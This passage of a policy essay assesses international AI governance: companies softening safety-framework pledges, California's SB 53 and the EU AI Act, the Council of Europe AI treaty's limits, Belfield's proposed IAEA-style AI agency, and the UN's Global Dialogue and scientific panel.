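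The clearest case is Anthropic, which in February 2026 replaced firm commitments in its framework, including one on pausing, with recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. METR's *Published company policies* shows four more versions since. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained its reasons at length, as the Seoul text requires. They contrast this with changes that xAI and Google DeepMind made in 2025 without a clear justification. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places, and Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it weigh the extra risk from its model against the risk from competitors' models.

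The Future of Life Institute has long favoured strong action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. But the evidence that Anthropic weakened its pledge doesn't depend on anyone's grading, since the text of the pledge changed and Stelling and colleagues describe the same change.

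Some revisions added to the frameworks. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation and the use of models inside the company, and Meta's describes risks in more detail. But companies are promising less about the hardest decision in these longer frameworks.

The best support for Csernatoni's view of voluntary norms is that a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, so a promise to pause is least reliable when competition is intense. The companies seem to agree. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that others could verify.

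### From promises to law

The best defence of the voluntary commitments is that parts of them have since become law. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier AI to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

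The EU took a less direct route. Its AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework with measurable levels of risk. Companies that don't sign still have the same legal duties. The Future of Life Institute observes that five leading companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

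The summits are far from the whole explanation for this. Velasco and colleagues write that the EU's code built on commitments from the summits, which it clearly resembles. But the EU had been designing its AI rules since 2021, and the idea of a safety framework came from METR in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, before Bletchley. Lawmakers could have copied it, or OpenAI's, without any summit. Seoul probably helped by spreading the practice to more companies and giving it a common outline, which made it harder for companies to object that such a requirement was impractical.

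These laws are also evidence against the idea that the summits displaced real action. The AI Act came into force between the Seoul and Paris summits, and California legislated after Paris. Companies said they would follow the White House commitments until regulation covered the same issues. Britain is a better candidate, because it hosted the first summit and still applies its AI principles only through existing law in each sector, but its government had chosen that approach in March 2023, before the summit. Csernatoni does not name a government that used a summit as an excuse not to legislate, though there may be one.

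The move into law also shows the limits of voluntary promises. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less, as long as the framework still covers what the law requires. Neither law is an international agreement, so the Chinese signatories can ignore both unless they do business in California or the EU.

### The case for the summits

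Velasco and colleagues offer the most developed alternative to Csernatoni's reading. They praise the regular meetings and credit the first two summits with finding a niche, because no other forum focused on the most capable AI. They also think the summits drove action by involving heads of state and strengthening the position of safety teams inside AI companies.

Their point about regular meetings is the most convincing, because a deadline at a public meeting is harder to forget than an open-ended pledge. Their claim about safety teams is plausible too, but the memo gives no evidence that an outsider could check. Two of the authors worked at Google DeepMind, and Google was one of the companies making the promises. The memo states that its authors do not all agree with every recommendation.

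They wanted to make the series less dependent on whoever happened to be hosting. Their plan has these main parts:

- a small core team that stays from one summit to the next, while each host keeps some freedom over its own event
- a main track on the governance of advanced AI, and a second track on wider public benefits
- cooperation among the previous, current and next hosts
- annual summits, with meetings in between to check progress on earlier promises

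The memo predates the Paris summit, and its optimism rested on two summits that had stayed close to frontier AI. It warned that later hosts might know less about AI safety, and that a broader agenda could draw the series into unrelated disputes. The Paris and then New Delhi summits did broaden the agenda, and New Delhi grew so large that Chatham House proposed splitting such meetings up. If the early summits succeeded because of their narrow focus, the series has since given up much of that focus. The memo is therefore only a partial rebuttal to Csernatoni. It gives good reasons to think that a focused summit can achieve something, but they don't apply to every summit in the series.

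### Who has a say

Another criticism is that civil society has had too little influence over what the summits produce. Csernatoni calls for meaningful participation by everyone with a stake, not only the most powerful governments and companies. In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed only to explain how, "if at all", they involve civil society, academics and the public in assessing their models' risks, so a company could comply by explaining that it does not involve them.

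The plan from Velasco and colleagues would do little to change this. They recommend places in the main track for the leading AI companies, because those companies build the systems under discussion, but no equivalent places for civil society. Other countries would join the second track, where the host sets the agenda. A small group of well-informed participants may well reach agreement sooner, but it would also let the companies help shape the rules for their own products, with few participants whose job is to object.

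Civil society has had a much larger part in checking the promises. The Seoul text created no body to monitor compliance, and the main public assessments come from the nonprofits METR, the Midas Project, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute. These groups cannot compel companies to answer. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index did not respond to its survey, and two of those, xAI and Mistral, had signed the commitments at Seoul.

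## The remedies: separate roles, binding treaties and formal coordination

Csernatoni proposes three remedies. First, each body would keep to the work that suits its strengths. The summits would handle fast-moving, high-risk technology, and the UN would address unequal access. The Council of Europe would focus on human rights, with its Framework Convention as a model for other regions, and the EU would promote its AI Act through bodies such as the OECD and the G7. Second, summits would become "launchpads for binding international agreements". Third, formal mechanisms would link the institutions.

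Csernatoni does not say who would assign the roles. Nobody has authority over all these bodies, and by her own account they compete for influence, so a body told to work only on unequal access might well refuse. Her plan also gives no role to the technical standards bodies or to China, although she considers China's work on audits and disclosure globally significant. It mentions the OECD and the G7 only as places where the EU can promote its rules. The EU's role is the oddest, because promoting its own model in every available forum is part of the governance arms race she wants to end.

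Csernatoni is just as vague about the treaties, and does not say what they would forbid or who would verify that governments complied. Her main worries are military applications and mass surveillance, and she also regrets the lack of a binding pause on high-risk development. These would probably need different treaties, since inspecting data centres and inspecting armies require different methods.

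Csernatoni also leaves unclear how separate roles would fit with the "unified, enforceable framework" she calls for in her last paragraph. They would be compatible if one treaty set general principles and later agreements added specific rules, with a suitable body running each agreement. The preamble of the Framework Convention allows for such additions. Csernatoni does not propose this arrangement, but it would give her most of what she asks for.

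### The Framework Convention as a model

The Framework Convention is the best available test of her case for treaties. A government that has signed it must still ratify it, which usually requires parliamentary approval, and is bound only once the treaty enters into force. That happens three to four months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it.

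The Council of Europe's AI treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from the Council's member states. Albania became the latest signatory in June 2026, the Council announced, but in late October the Dutch Treaty Database still listed only the EU's ratification. Four more signatories must ratify, and at least three of them must be member states because the EU is not one. If the last of the four ratified in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

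The list of signatories understates European support. Only 15 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states have signed, but another 27 belong to the EU, which joined as a bloc. Only four members are neither signatories nor in the EU. Support is weaker among non-member states. According to the Council of Europe, eleven of them took part in the drafting, and five of those have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

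Csernatoni wondered whether the BRICS+ countries would be interested in signing the treaty. They cannot sign at present because it is open only to member states, the EU and countries that helped to draft it. China would have to wait until the treaty is in force and then receive an invitation, which requires the consent of every party.

The convention's text mostly supports her complaint that it is weak on enforcement. Each party must report on its actions within two years of joining, and a conference of the parties can make recommendations. Governments settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. The convention provides no court or penalties, and a party can leave with about three months' notice.

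The convention's domestic requirements have more substance. Each party must have an independent body to oversee compliance, with the powers and resources to do so. A government that takes this seriously can make the treaty's rules enforceable in its own country, but the other parties can do little more than criticize a government that doesn't.

The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act. The convention's rules will therefore be enforceable in the EU, but mainly because of a law the EU had already passed. Norway says it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, while Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures". Companies in different countries could face quite different rules under the same treaty.

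Its coverage is a bigger problem for Csernatoni's argument:

| Subject | What the Framework Convention requires |
|---|---|
| Military use | Nothing, because national defence is outside its scope |
| Surveillance for national security | Parties need not apply the convention, on the understanding that they respect international law and democratic institutions |
| Systems not yet available for use | Very little, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
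| Private companies | Parties must address the risks, but may choose their own measures |
| Bans and moratoriums | Each party must assess whether it needs one for uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

Even if every country ratified this treaty, it would not limit military AI or pause frontier development, and governments could exempt any surveillance they carried out for national security. Csernatoni notices the vague language on national security, but she does not mention that the treaty excludes defence. Because of that exclusion, the treaty she recommends as a model does not cover one of her two main worries.

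### Strict terms or wide membership

These gaps are partly the result of getting governments to agree. Fewer governments will accept a treaty with strict terms, and loosening the terms to attract more of them reduces what the treaty requires.

The Council of Europe faced this choice in 2020, when a preparatory study weighed an ordinary convention, with concrete duties and individual rights, against a framework convention of broad principles (Vladislava Stoyanova, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The study gave three arguments for the framework: detailed duties might be premature, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to be bound. Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, finds that negotiators then lowered the level of protection further, partly by regulating private companies only indirectly.

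So far the looser terms have not brought wide membership, but two years is not long for a treaty, and the EU took twenty months to ratify this one. The United States remains a signatory but seems unlikely to ratify, since its government now prefers voluntary arrangements with AI companies. Csernatoni was right to warn that the 2024 election could put progress at risk.

Stoyanova argues that the AI treaty's abstract duties are not necessarily weak, because the treaty ties them to existing human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding, regularly draws on other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and it could use the AI treaty's principles in the same way. Csernatoni overlooks this possible route to enforcement. However, it would not reach the United States, Canada or Japan, and nobody will know how much it adds until the court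 decides such a case.

### A plan with inspectors

A much more detailed plan for binding institutions appeared a month before Csernatoni's essay. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safeguards for nuclear energy, inspects facilities and promotes peaceful uses. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, expects it to grow out of existing work in five stages:

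1. National AI safety institutes test new frontier models and share the results.
2. The institutes develop common methods through their international network.
3. Governments use the AI summits to agree on levels of risk and the safeguards that each level requires.
4. Monitors check whether companies and states comply, at first by comparing company documents with independent findings.
5. Inspectors begin trial audits of the largest data centres.

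The summits would therefore be a step toward binding rules, much as Csernatoni wants. Belfield also suggests a permanent secretariat to continue work between summits and check that companies keep their promises. The new agency would both share the benefits of AI and police its risks, two jobs that Csernatoni gives to separate bodies.

He says a second agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would enforce the rules. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's safeguards. Only a few companies, all in the United States or allied countries, can make these chips, and stockpiling would not help for long because each generation soon goes out of date. Governments would therefore have a strong reason to accept strict terms, which could ease the trade-off between strict rules and wide membership.

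The plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous numbers of advanced chips. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less convincing if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed that need. He also expects some countries to resent a system that divides the world into those with and without access, a familiar complaint about the nuclear treaty.

Bringing in China is the hardest problem. Belfield thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to US chip controls and fears of espionage. According to figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI, reported by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. An allied agency could therefore cover most of the world's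 large-scale computing and still exclude the rival its members worry about most. Companies inside the agreement would then have reason to complain that the safeguards held them back.

Under the third stage of Belfield's plan, later summits were to settle technical thresholds, but the Paris and New Delhi meetings broadened the agenda instead. Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations for Paris, had called for a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them, but the summit did not create one. Csernatoni's essay does not mention this proposal, although it is close to what she wants summits to do.

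Even willing governments would need time. The IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its inspection model, and Belfield expects AI institutions to take years or decades. But the UN panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. Treaties may therefore have to set up bodies that can update technical rules, because limits written into the treaty text would soon be out of date.

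### Can the EU still export its rules?

The EU's role in Csernatoni's plan depends on other governments wanting to follow it. The Brussels effect can partly work without their support, because companies that sell in the EU may find it cheaper to follow its rules everywhere. Csernatoni doubts that the AI Act will spread by itself, so she wants the EU to use diplomacy as well.

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, by 16 months. At the UN in July, the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom. Csernatoni had asked for this kind of diplomacy, but the delay made the warning less persuasive.

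In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) warned that by turning towards deregulation, the EU might erode the Brussels effect and weaken its own bargaining power in international forums. Her main example was the European Commission's decision to drop a proposed directive on liability for AI. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to win compensation by reducing their burden of proving how the system caused the harm.

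In the same paper, Csernatoni argues that loosening rules would not solve Europe's main problems, which she identifies as scarce investment, a fragmented market and dependence on foreign infrastructure. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital for AI, compared with $68 billion in the United States. She accepts that Europe's reputation for strict regulation deters some investors. But a gap this large probably has several causes, and a short delay to one law is unlikely to close it.

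Her warning about credibility is plausible but unproven, since she does not name a country that dropped plans to copy the AI Act because the EU was retreating. The delay also has a more innocent explanation, which is that companies need technical standards to show that they comply, and the European standards bodies had only recently approved the first one from their AI committee when Tanner and colleagues held their discussion in July 2026. A government might prefer to copy a law that arrives late but works, though it will have to wait longer to find out whether this one does. Meanwhile, the EU is asking others to adopt duties that it has not yet imposed on its own companies.

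### The UN's wider role

Csernatoni wants the UN to work on unequal access. Her mistake in crediting the Global Digital Compact to UNESCO matters here because the compact belongs to the UN General Assembly, which includes every UN member and can set up new bodies. The Assembly has since created the two that the compact promised, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

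The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 members, along with companies, researchers and civil society. The consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank help with building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

This partly supports Csernatoni, since governments do seem to want the UN to work on access. But the UN Dialogue's agenda also covered safety and human rights, and the UN panel's first report discusses security risks and slow progress on methods for controlling AI agents. Some participants in the July discussion welcomed this wider scope. Countries without leading AI companies have good reason to welcome it, because a strict division of labour could give them a say on access while a smaller group decided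 on safety.

The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. This is a sensible choice for a body that needs the trust of rival governments. But the panel warns in its report that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, so another body has to turn incomplete evidence into rules.

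The Global Dialogue is the obvious candidate, but its current mandate allows only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The panel's mandate lasts three years. Several participants in the July discussion found the first session too abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. The panel plans a brief on how well different governance instruments work, which could provide some of the evidence missing from Csernatoni's case for treaties.

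### Formal links between the bodies

One participant thought the UN could act like the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating existing institutions without writing new frameworks. This resembles Csernatoni's third remedy, but the UN cannot make those institutions follow. Much of the coordination is informal. Bengio, for example, also leads the international scientific report that began at Bletchley, and participants noticed that the two reports identify many of the same risks. This agreement is useful, but it could fade when the people involved change.

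Stronger links already exist in treaties. The Framework Convention requires EU member states to apply EU rules in their dealings with one another, as long as they respect the convention's purpose, which reduces the risk of conflict between the two sets of rules. The nuclear treaties go further. They allow countries to export certain materials only to states that accept IAEA safeguards, so one institution's decisions have consequences under another's rules. Csernatoni could have proposed something similar for AI, such as a rule that summits must respond to the panel's findings.

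The next AI summit, due in Geneva in June 2027, offers a modest chance to try this. It will come about a month after the Global Dialogue meets in New York, where governments will also review the Global Digital Compact. Switzerland already convenes the AI for Good summit with the UN's telecommunications agency, so it has experience running such events with a UN body. The Swiss organisers could ask the panel to present its next report in Geneva and governments to respond in writing. That would not require a treaty and would give the summit a specific task that the Global Dialogue has not yet taken on.
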